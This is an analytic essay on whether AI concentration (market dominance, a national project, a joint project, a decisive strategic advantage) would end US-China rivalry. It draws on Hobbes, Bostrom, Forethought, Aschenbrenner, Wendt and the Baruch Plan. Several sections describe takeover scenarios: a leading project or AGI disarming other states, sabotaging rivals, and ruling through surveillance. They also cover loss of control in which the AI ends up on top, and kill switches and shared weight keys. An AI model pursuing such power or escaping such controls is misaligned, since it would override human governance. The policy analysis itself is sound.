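# Would a single dominant AI developer end geopolitical rivalry?

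## What concentration and rivalry mean here

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. The companies compete for customers, investment and engineers, and the two governments compete for the military and economic advantages that the systems may bring. Few companies can do this work, and the number could fall further because of takeovers, the cost of computing, government orders, or one developer getting too far ahead for others to catch up. People disagree about how this would affect the competition.

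Some expect a single dominant AI developer to end geopolitical rivalry, since nobody could catch up with it. Others expect this only if several states jointly own the winning project. A third group, following the German jurist Carl Schmitt, thinks people would keep dividing into friends and enemies whoever held the technology. Still others think the attempt to dominate would create rivals, because a state that sees a competitor about to become unbeatable has a strong reason to act before that happens.

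AI raises this question in a way that a search engine monopoly would not, because many researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and then superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. AI systems already do part of the engineering for their successors. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that if this feedback loop speeds up, one state could very quickly gain a decisive lead. Scholars of international relations call the present system of states anarchic, meaning only that no authority stands above the states. Rendall et al. argue that a state with a decisive lead could replace this anarchy with a hierarchy, and that if the state lost control of its AI, the AI might end up at the top instead.

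Building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", according to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A state that built AGI would still have to turn that capability into wealth, weapons and influence at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes it would fail.

Part of the disagreement is about what the technology can do, but much of it comes from using "concentration" and "rivalry" to mean several different things.

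### Four kinds of concentration

Concentration means a fall in the number of independent actors able to build frontier AI, at the extreme to one. One firm could dominate the market. One government could lead or control a single effort (a national project), or several states could own and govern one together (a joint project). Or a company, a state or a group of states could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all others if it chooses.

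Suppose that five laboratories can build frontier AI, three of them American and two Chinese. If Washington merges the three American laboratories, they stop competing with each other. The two Chinese laboratories keep their staff, chips and government backing, but now face one opponent, the American state, instead of three laboratories. If a treaty merges all five, America and China also stop racing to build the systems first. India and the Gulf states still have no laboratory, and they may have no vote in the joint project.

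| Kind of concentration | What happens to the five laboratories | Competition that stops | Who remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm dominates the market | One American laboratory takes nearly all the customers | The contest for customers | Any laboratory that a government or investor will fund at a loss, and both governments |
| National project | The three American laboratories merge under Washington | The contest among American laboratories | Both Chinese laboratories and the Chinese state |
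| Joint project | All five merge under a treaty | The contest between America and China to build first | States outside the treaty, and members who disagree about control |
| Decisive strategic advantage | One actor gets too far ahead for the others to resist | Whatever the leader chooses to stop | People and states without the means to resist |

Market dominance would reduce rivalry the least. Others can still build AI when one firm has nearly all the customers, and a government that wants AI for its army will pay for a laboratory that sells nothing. The dominant firm also has to deal with its own government. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the leading laboratories as geopolitical actors in their own right and points to the dispute between the American company Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use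 of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, while American forces were using the company's Claude model in operations in Iran. Market dominance would not end that kind of conflict and would probably raise its stakes.

A decisive strategic advantage depends on the size of a developer's lead, which can be enormous even when many competitors remain. Ten laboratories could keep working while an eleventh had the power to shut them down at any time. A lone developer of AGI, on the other hand, might have no decisive advantage if, as CNAS thinks possible, it could not convert the capability into power. Rendall and colleagues also report that some writers maintain espionage would soon wipe out any lead, and that the political scientist James Fearon argues countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence.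 If Fearon is right, the leader could not dominate a nuclear-armed state at will, because that state could still threaten retaliation.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the end point a singleton, a world order with one highest decision-making agency and no effective challenger. A decisive strategic advantage is different: it is a lead large enough to seize that position. The holder might decline to use it, in which case no singleton follows. States might also set up a singleton by agreement, although none of them could have conquered the rest. The term can cover both a world dictatorship and a world federation, so people who picture different forms will naturally disagree about whether to want one.

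### Competition, rivalry and enmity

Companies in commercial competition want the same customers. The law limits what they may do to one another, and the loser goes bankrupt or finds a buyer. In a growing market, all of them can do well for years.

Rivalry is sustained competition between actors who each treat the other's gain as their own loss. Two companies can be rivals, but the rivalry between the United States and China matters more here because no court has authority over them and neither can go out of business. Rivals can still cooperate, since two states can want to beat each other and also want to avoid a war that neither intended. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended an agreement with China on the military use of AI and, in the same interview, told American laboratories to keep their technological lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military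 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Enmity, in Schmitt's sense, is stronger than rivalry. It is public opposition between groups that includes the real possibility of killing, and most rivalries never reach it. A merger can end commercial competition by making two companies into one, but it is much less clear how a change in who owns AI laboratories would affect groups prepared to fight each other over territory, religion or independence.

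Rivalry can worsen through the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. The fight over chips follows this pattern. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, as reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent presents the American lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A Chinese planner can see the restrictions as a reason to depend on American hardware as little as possible.

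Superintelligence would make the dilemma worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that some writers expect the first holder of superintelligence to be able to take over the world, and that this possibility, real or not, could set off an arms race. They also think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. CNAS takes a similar but more hedged view. It judges that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that Chinese developers do not organise their work around it as Silicon Valley does. If these judgements are right, an American rush for dominance could push China into a race, though holding back could give China the lead if they are wrong.

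### Three ways for rivalry to end

People who agree on who is competing with whom can still mean different things by an end to rivalry. They may mean that the other competitors lose the means to compete, the motive to compete, or the organisation to act together.

Export controls restrict a country's means of competing. Bessent said in November that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American designer Nvidia, was still the most advanced one that China could buy under licence. He also said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If he is right, the controls have slowed China without reducing its wish to compete. They may even have strengthened that wish, but his remarks aren't enough to show this, since China might have wanted its own chip industry anyway.

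The motive for rivalry is harder to change. Rendall and colleagues collect several reasons AGI might weaken it. Rapid growth could ease tensions between states, and scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict. AI could help monitor arms control agreements and might let governments make promises they cannot later break. None of these effects requires one developer to win. Several seem more likely if the benefits are spread widely, which is part of the appeal of a joint project.

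A hundred weaker states, each with a grievance and some power, might together be able to stop the leader, but only if they are organised enough to communicate, trust one another and agree on who takes the risks. A leader with superior AI could read their messages, buy off half of them, or shape what their citizens read. CNAS lists consolidated influence over the global information environment as one of five mechanisms by which AGI could shift power, along with economic growth, military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and downstream political effects. A leader who used that influence to keep opponents apart would have peace of a kind, though they would still oppose it.

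These outcomes also differ in how long they last. If others lack only the means, rivalry comes back when the leader's advantage shrinks or somebody steals the technology. If they lack only the organisation, the leader has to keep them apart forever, and one lapse may be enough for rivalry to return. If they no longer have a motive, nobody has to enforce anything. The claim that a dominant developer would end rivalry is therefore much weaker if it means that nobody could fight back than if it means that nobody would want to, and evidence for the weaker claim is not evidence for the stronger one.

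### Where things stood in late November 2026

None of the four kinds of concentration existed. Several American companies worked at or near the frontier, and the lead kept shifting among them. Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of innovation. Chinese developers were close behind, though observers dispute how close. Segal calls the AI world bipolar, but his figures show that the two poles were unequal. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's performance in clusters of graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, and China had 15 per cent. Most of the American funding was private. Companies invested over $109 billion in AI in 2024, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year.

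There was no national project, although the idea had official backers. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

The Trump administration chose to leave the companies separate. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's new name for all AI, whether or not it is superintelligent in the usual sense.) The signatories declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work,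 an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all of them. The companies also agreed to meet and set common safety standards. These commitments are voluntary, as The Free Press Journal's *‘Unites States’* (2026) reported, though Trump called the document "almost like a constitution". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) characterised the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

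The accord does not reduce the number of developers. Trump also did not present the contest with China as one that several parties could win. Rendall and colleagues quote him as proclaiming earlier in September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force, but this did not involve merging the laboratories.

Nothing like a joint project existed either, but the two governments had begun to talk. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that they had last held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024, and that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new one. At their Washington summit in September, the two leaders established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. The White House promised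 the next exchange by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there for an hour on 19 November. Bessent afterwards announced a narrower result, saying both presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI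 should not take major military action on its own. He described no separate session of officials and no exchange of testing methods, so it is unclear whether the promised round of the dialogue took place beyond the presidents' own meeting. In the Chinese account in Global Times, Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's version but less specific.

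The disputes over chips and export controls continued after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In his speech at the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump also rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI, or anything else that might control or restrain it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. A joint project would require the United States to accept such shared control.

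## The argument that one dominant developer would end rivalry

The argument begins with Hobbes's explanation of why people fight. In *Leviathan*, his seventeenth-century book on government, he claimed that people with no ruler over them would live in a war of each against each, even if most of them were peaceful. He thought people were roughly equal, since the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or by joining with others. He named three causes of quarrel: competition, distrust (which he called "diffidence"), and glory. These lead people to attack for gain, for safety, and over insults, respectively. Distrust can lead even a contented farmer to attack, because he has to fear that his neighbours will band together and take his land. His safest course is to subdue them first, and they can reason the same way about him.

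Hobbes thought war could exist without fighting. He compared it to bad weather, which is a run of days when rain is likely rather than a single shower. Two states that never fight are at war in this sense if each knows the other might attack.

His remedy was a common power strong enough to frighten everyone into keeping their promises. The farmer no longer has to strike first, because the sovereign will punish anyone who attacks him. A common power removes fear as a motive for fighting, but does much less about greed and pride. Neighbours may still covet each other's land, but they hold back because they expect punishment.

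Hobbes described kings, who have no common power above them, as gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another. But he did not think they suffered as individuals would without such a power, since a state can keep its own people safe and at work while it watches its neighbours. Later writers applied his argument about individuals to states, partly because a nuclear attack could destroy a whole state as quickly as one person can kill another.

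The political scientist Alexander Wendt argues in *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003) that Hobbes gives people a reason to obey an existing government but does not explain how people who distrust each other could create one, since whoever disarms first is defenseless against everyone who hasn't. A dominant developer could avoid this problem. Hobbes allowed that a sovereign might come to power by force as well as by agreement, and a developer with a large enough lead would not need anybody's trust.

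### Bostrom's case for a singleton

In Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a singleton has two main powers. It can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and who holds which territory. Bostrom thinks the main benefit would be solving coordination problems, in which everyone would do better if everyone held back, but each gains by going ahead. For example, two laboratories might both prefer to test their new models for another six months, but release them early because neither trusts the other to wait. An agency with power over both could order the delay.

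Bostrom lists four things a singleton could do that he thinks matter for the future of humanity. It could stop arms races, which are expensive even when no war follows. It could prevent a race to colonise space, which would use up resources that everyone might have shared, according to a model by the economist Robin Hanson. It could keep competition from slowly selecting for ways of life that nobody would choose. And it could stop one state or group from using a decisive technological advantage to harm everyone else.

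That last danger is a problem for anyone who hopes for a dominant developer, because the developer might be the group that does the harm. Bostrom accepts that such a group could go on to form a singleton itself, but he argues that a singleton set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.

Bostrom also acknowledges that a singleton could go wrong. Today, a state that ruins its economy may lose people to its neighbours, copy their better ideas, or fall behind and have to reform. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, so none of this would help. A good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it for this reason. Bostrom thinks a singleton could in any case contain many independent people and groups pursuing their own aims, as a liberal democracy does. According to the EA Forum entry on the subject, which refers readers to Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*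 (2014), humanity would only have to behave roughly like a coherent agent to count as a singleton.

So a singleton in Bostrom's sense would end arms races between states, but it would not have to end disagreement or even competition. He thinks it more likely than not that one will eventually form, partly because people have organised themselves into ever larger units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states. It could form, for example, if a single agency made a breakthrough in AI and used its superior technology to stop others from catching up. He gave this route only a few lines in 2005.

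### From the first AGI to a world government

*AGI and World Government* (2026) fills in the missing steps. It is a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Its author describes it as work in progress and holds its policy conclusions weakly. The argument starts by assuming that the first project to build AGI can align it, that is, make it pursue the goals its developers choose. Many researchers dispute this assumption.

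If the project can choose its AI's goals, it has to decide what those goals are. It would write a constitution or model specification, a document that sets out how the AI should behave. No such document can cover everything, so somebody has to settle the unclear cases and approve any changes. The most obvious arrangement is to give the project's governing board the final say over both. The board would then control the AI and, through it, the later systems the project builds.

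The next step is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that AGI soon leads to superintelligence. Forethought considers this fairly likely. If the explosion is large enough and nobody restrains the project in time, the project gains a decisive strategic advantage. It might then automate over 99 per cent of the economy, quickly build an army, disarm every other military without bloodshed, and take control of resources in space. It could also stop others from developing superintelligence by sabotage, persuasion or force. The author calls all this speculative but plausible.

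At that point the project decides what happens to everyone else. It might publish its models or give them to political leaders, but nobody could force it to. Forethought therefore calls it a de facto world government, even if nobody planned one.

Nearly everything on Forethought's list takes away other people's means of competing. A state whose army the project has disarmed can't fight, even if its citizens want to. Persuasion is the exception, because it could change what people want, but Forethought mentions it only as one way to stop a competing superintelligence. It does not argue that the rest of the world would come to accept the project's rule.

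How far ahead the project gets depends on three things: how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how much of it can happen without help from outsiders. If one project is six months ahead of the next, and AI research speeds up so much that ten years of progress take one year, its lead is worth five years of progress at the old pace. If the rapid improvement stops after a few months, the others can catch up. And if the leader needs chips, machines or electricity from other countries, those countries can demand a share of the results. Forethought says only that the evidence cannot rule out AI progress that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated. It also thinks that bottlenecks might slow progress so much that competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope.

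According to Forethought, a private company is the least likely to reach this position, because its own government starts with far more hard power, can monitor what the company does, and can take control once the company looks too powerful. Even if the company had the best model in the world, its staff and data centres would still be in territory the government controls. Forethought expects the government to step in, which would create a hasty government project. If that is right, market dominance would probably be a stage on the way to a national project.

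A government project has no such overseer at home. Other countries could still threaten war, or refuse to supply parts for making chips, until the leading country gave them a copy of the model. Forethought thinks a group of governments would be somewhat harder to pressure, so a joint project would be more likely than a national one to become a world government.

Straus (2025), in *AI will create a World Government*, reaches a similar result without assuming that people stay in control. He expects the first AGI to race ahead of any other, block competitors before they emerge, and set up its own world government. He suggests that AI surveillance might let this government find and restrain individual offenders anywhere in the world, so it wouldn't have to keep the peace by going to war against whole nations. But Straus admits that the same surveillance could produce a worse totalitarianism than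 any before it, and he offers little reason to expect the AGI to avoid this beyond the hope that people could persuade it.

### How much of a lead would be enough

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known estimate of how large a decisive lead would have to be. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he says he thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be militarily decisive, and that even a few months might be enough if progress is very fast.

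His main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops were dug in. The US-led coalition had roughly as many troops but was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology, with guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights. It won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

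Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A two-year lead would then equal more than twenty years of progress at the current pace, about the gap between the coalition and Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, when the ground war lasted 100 hours. But if superintelligence only doubled the speed of military research, the same lead would equal four years, and a gap that small would be unlikely to decide a war so quickly.

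Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome a nuclear deterrent too. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage weapons on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

Fearon disagrees, in a paper in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that AGI would provide neither a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power nor a perfect defence against its missiles. The defender could use decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks, and find other ways to deliver a bomb. The attacker could never test the whole operation under real conditions. If an attack destroyed 99 per cent of a country's 300 warheads, three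 would be left, and the attacker may lose three cities.

Fearon's objection seems strong for the early years, when a leader would have new weapons but little experience with them. It is less clear how long the objection would hold against a developer that kept getting further ahead, because the defender's countermeasures would have to keep working against technology that nobody has yet seen. But the argument that dominance would lead to world government depends on the disarming step working almost perfectly.

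### A lead as time for safety

Rivalry might become less dangerous well before anyone could disarm anyone else. A developer far ahead can slow down to do safety work that it would have a reason to skip if a competitor were close behind. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner suggests that a leader might have to stop for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure its systems are safe, or move much of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it controllable.

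A developer with a two-year lead could pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead, while one with a two-month lead would fall four months behind. Aschenbrenner therefore expects a close race to continue without pauses, even if both sides know the danger. He thinks a treaty to slow down is fanciful, because a side that cheated could gain a decisive advantage from a few months of secret work.

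A lead gives the developer the chance to be careful, but doesn't guarantee that it will be. The leader might misjudge the risks, or press on because it wants the power sooner. Pausing also uses up some of its lead, so it needs to know roughly how far behind the others are. If it underestimates their progress, it may pause too long and lose its lead, and if it overestimates their progress, it may rush unnecessarily.

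Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to use their lead to offer China and other adversaries a deal once it is clear that the allies will win. The allies would promise not to interfere in those states' affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, those states would accept limits on building it themselves. He compares this with the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, which offered states help with nuclear power and were backed by American military strength. He thinks the losing side would accept because it would have no better option, and that the offer might also stop it from trying something desperate. However, other states may not wait for such an offer.

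Besides disarming the losing side, the deal could give it some reason to be content. A government that gets cheap medicine, rapid growth and a promise that nobody will overthrow it has less to gain from competing. But the promise depends on the leader's goodwill, because a leader with a decisive strategic advantage could break it without consequences. The weaker state would still feel the distrust that Hobbes thought only a common power could cure. Aschenbrenner himself writes that anyone would find it hard to resist using such power to crush opponents.

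It is also unclear how well Aschenbrenner predicts politics. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compares the forecasts in the 2024 essay with later events and finds the essay more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. The offer to China and China's acceptance of it are both political forecasts.

One of the eight scenarios in Pavel, Ke and colleagues' *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a 2025 report from RAND, an American research organisation, is a milder version of American dominance. In this scenario, "The New '90s", centralised development of AGI strengthens the United States and other actors trail behind, according to *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), the RAND newsletter that announced the report. The name recalls the decade after the Soviet Union collapsed, when no other state came close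 to American power. In another scenario, "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, especially China.

The two scenarios illustrate why many people in Washington would like development to be centralised, but they describe possible futures and do not show that centralisation would favour the United States. Even if it did, the states that fell behind would still have governments, armies and ambitions. "The New '90s" describes unipolarity, in which one state is far stronger than any other but does not rule them. Rivals may decide that competing is hopeless for now, and how long they would go on thinking so has to be judged from the historical record.

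### How the wish to compete might fade

So far the argument mostly concerns what other states could do. Showing that they would no longer want to compete requires a theory of why they want to. Bostrom briefly describes a singleton that forms because all advanced cultures come to accept the same basic values. The wish to fight over values might then disappear, but no developer has to become dominant for this to happen. Two philosophical theories go further, and both trace conflict to a desire for recognition.

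Alexandre Kojève, a Russian-born philosopher, lectured on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s. In his reading of Hegel, people want others to acknowledge their worth, and will risk their lives for it. History begins with a fight in which one person gives in to save his life and becomes the other's slave. Neither is satisfied, because the slave gets no recognition and the master gets it only from someone he looks down on. Kojève thought wars and revolutions would continue until everyone had recognition, in what he called the universal and homogeneous state. It would be universal because it included all of humanity, leaving no foreign powers, and homogeneous because it had no masters or slaves, only citizens who recognised one another as equals.

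In *The End of History and the Last Man*, Fukuyama argues that two forces drive history, modern science and the struggle for recognition, but he expects history to end with many sovereign states. Wendt finds this puzzling, because Fukuyama also calls deep attachment to a nation irrational. If history is the unfolding of reason, it should not end before people have overcome such attachments. Wendt also argues that state sovereignty is a form of unequal recognition, because a state protects its own citizens but keeps the right to kill foreigners in war, whatever they have done as individuals.

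Wendt therefore expects a world state, which he defines as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He guesses it will take 100 to 200 years. Two pressures push towards it. States that fear each other keep developing more destructive weapons, which makes wars less bearable. Meanwhile, people and groups who lack recognition keep struggling for it. In his account, states begin as enemies with no rights against each other, then accept one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars. Next they give up war among themselves, then defend each other against attack, and finally hand control of organised force to a common authority.

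They need this last stage because a promise of recognition is not secure if the stronger party can withdraw it. A small country may live next to a friendly great power for a century and still depend on its neighbour's goodwill. Only an authority that can enforce the small country's rights changes this. Wendt does not think the authority needs a single army or leader, and countries could keep their own cultures and local politics.

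As evidence, Wendt cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC and has about 200 states today. He admits that such counts cannot settle the matter and that the number of states rose in the twentieth century as colonies became independent. In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, Shannon and Wendt (2005) later debated whether the theory leaves enough room for human choice, and Shannon denied that a world state is inevitable. For the question of a dominant developer, it would be enough for Wendt to be right about what makes a world state last.

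Even in Wendt's world state, where enmity would end, some competition would continue. Wendt distinguishes thin recognition, which means legal standing as an independent person or group with rights, from thick recognition, which means respect for whatever makes someone special. A world state can give everybody thin recognition but not thick recognition, since people may want to be the most successful, the most virtuous or God's chosen people, and they can't all be. Wendt expects these struggles to go on forever, but under laws that stop people from killing over them.

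A developer could not create a stable world state by conquest alone. Wendt calls a world state without equal recognition an empire, and expects it to break up in the long run because its subjects would try to leave. If the Axis powers had conquered the world in the Second World War, he argues, the conquered peoples would either have revolted or have won recognition as equals. But he thinks a conqueror that recognised everyone as full and equal members could create a stable world state without the stages in between.

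It is doubtful that a dominant developer would share power, because the lead that let it conquer the world would also weaken its reasons to share. Wendt expects great powers to eventually accept a world state because weaker states will join together and acquire ever more destructive weapons, making it too dangerous to refuse them. A developer that could disarm everyone would not face that danger. Whoever is in charge might still care that recognition from people who have no choice is worth little, but that depends on their character.

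The same lead casts doubt on Wendt's claim that an empire must eventually collapse. Bostrom thinks that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies could keep a singleton stable forever. Wendt himself notes that unequal societies have lasted for long periods because people feared the rulers, could not organise against them, or had learned to think they deserved no better. Advanced AI could strengthen all three causes. If it did, people might stop competing but resent their position for centuries. Kojève and Wendt's reason for people to lose the desire to compete would apply only if the winner granted them equal rights that they could enforce against it, and nobody could make the winner do that.

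## The argument for a single project shared by several states

A joint project would settle everyone's rights before anyone had won, and its supporters hope that rivalry would then end by consent. If the United States and China both own the project, a breakthrough helps both, and neither has to fear that the other will achieve it first.

Supporters of American dominance also want a single developer, but they would leave everyone else relying on its goodwill. The members of a joint project would have votes, shares and perhaps passwords to use against a member that misbehaved. They would still fear that some member was secretly running a second project or would seize the shared one. Most of the detail in the proposals is meant to address one of these fears.

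### One laboratory and a ban on the rest

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposed an institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to build advanced AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis worry more about losing control of AI than about rivalry between states. They think inspecting a powerful system after training is too late, because it may become dangerous during training. Somebody therefore has to watch the training and be able to stop it, which they think requires one closely guarded facility and a ban everywhere else.

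Member states would enforce the ban by limiting access to computing power. Most AI companies rent their chips from cloud providers, which already track how much each customer uses. Each state would order the providers on its territory to refuse training runs above a set size. The suggested limit is 10²⁴ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Members would check one another's enforcement and refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, would stay legal.

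The facility would have no connection to the internet, and its scientists would work in separate groups under strict background checks. They would start with models no more capable than existing ones and try to prove them safe before slowly moving to more capable ones. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral site such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. Those two countries could launch the project with a few supporters, provided they promised early that every other country could join. The first products would probably be scientific, such as new medicines, which cost almost nothing to share once discovered. Later, members would also share the profits from more general systems.

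Wide membership makes secrets harder to keep, a problem acknowledged in the proposal. The proposed solution is to let many countries join the ban and receive the benefits while only a few take part in the most advanced research. The other members would then have to rely on those few to tell them what the facility was building.

The proposal also doesn't specify how members would vote. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, expect MAGIC to go ahead with an innovation once world leaders and AI experts have decided that it is safe and beneficial. But if American experts approved a new model and Chinese experts did not, someone would have to make the final decision, and whoever did would hold much of the power that the members meant to share. Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries would first ban large training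 runs at home, and that these bans would lead to a treaty.

### A coalition of democracies

Forethought pays much more attention to who decides. It thinks the first AGI project might turn into a world government, so it asks what sort of project one would want in that case. It says only that this possibility makes certain features more desirable.

Under this proposal, governments would run the project, because company boards were not designed to govern political power, and an AI controlled by a chief executive could make that person a dictator. Several governments would share control, so that if one became authoritarian the others could oppose it. They would all be democracies, mainly because the United States would have to give up a lot of power to a body representing the whole world, and might develop AI alone if others pushed for one.

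Forethought also argues that a global body would add little. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens gives a hundred million times as many people a say, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion gives only about ten times as many people a say. This may be a fair measure of the diversity of moral views in a government, but it is a poor guide to rivalry, because the people left out include 1.4 billion Chinese, whose government has nuclear weapons and its own AI laboratories.

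Each country's votes would be weighted, and the weights would stay fixed. If votes followed population, a country could gain control by increasing its population, which might become easy if digital minds counted as citizens. If every country had one vote, around a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. The arrangement would have a time limit, because people would design a better permanent one after more thought and with help from advanced AI. Countries outside the project would get large benefits and believable assurances that it would respect their sovereignty. Without these, they might steal the models, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack.

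Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns these features into a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chipmaking. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. A further 10 per cent would go to countries that have not trained large models without permission or attacked a member. Countries and companies that joined later could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but only countries would vote.

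With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. For those, the United States would need the support of at least five of its eight partners.

The draft also includes measures to stop the United States from keeping the AGI for itself. Half the data centres would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut them down. The project would encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Forethought proposes this only if it is technically feasible. The switches would also have to keep working if the host government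 tried to disconnect them.

The United States would gain money, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips by joining a shared project. If these benefits did not persuade it, Forethought suggests that allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, sell them to China instead, or build their own AGI. It considers these threats far-fetched today but more plausible if governments came to believe that superintelligence was near. Forming the project might therefore cause a serious dispute between the United States and its allies.

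### The Baruch Plan

Rivals have tried to put a decisive technology under common ownership before. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. That March, a board of consultants to the State Department, chaired by David Lilienthal and strongly influenced by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, argued that inspection alone could not peacefully prevent other countries from building them. Much of the work needed to fuel a power station is also needed to make a bomb, so if countries did this work themselves, inspectors would have to guess at their intentions.

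The board therefore wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and the plants that could make material for bombs. National governments could run safer activities under licence. A country that opened its own uranium mine would be breaking the rules whatever its purpose, so inspectors would only have to find the mine. MAGIC's ban on large training runs likewise doesn't require anyone to prove that the developer meant harm. The board also wanted to spread the authority's plants among several countries, so that if a government seized the plants on its territory, there would still be others elsewhere. Forethought's proposal would spread out its data centres for a similar reason.

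President Truman's negotiator, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented the American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He kept international ownership or managerial control of the dangerous activities and added guaranteed punishment for violators. The permanent members of the Security Council, including the Soviet Union, could normally veto its decisions, but Baruch insisted that no state should be able to use the veto to escape punishment.

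The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons, destroy all existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect, and work out controls afterwards.

The order of steps in each plan would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, foreign inspectors would have learned where Soviet mines and factories were while the United States still had bombs to drop on them. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check for a Soviet bomb program, which already existed.

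The dispute over the veto was also about trust. The Soviet Union had few allies in the United Nations in 1946, and it expected that without a veto, a Western majority would decide whether it had cheated and what to do about it. Baruch thought a punishment was worthless if the guilty party could veto it. On 30 December the Commission adopted a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan still needed Soviet consent. The talks deadlocked in 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

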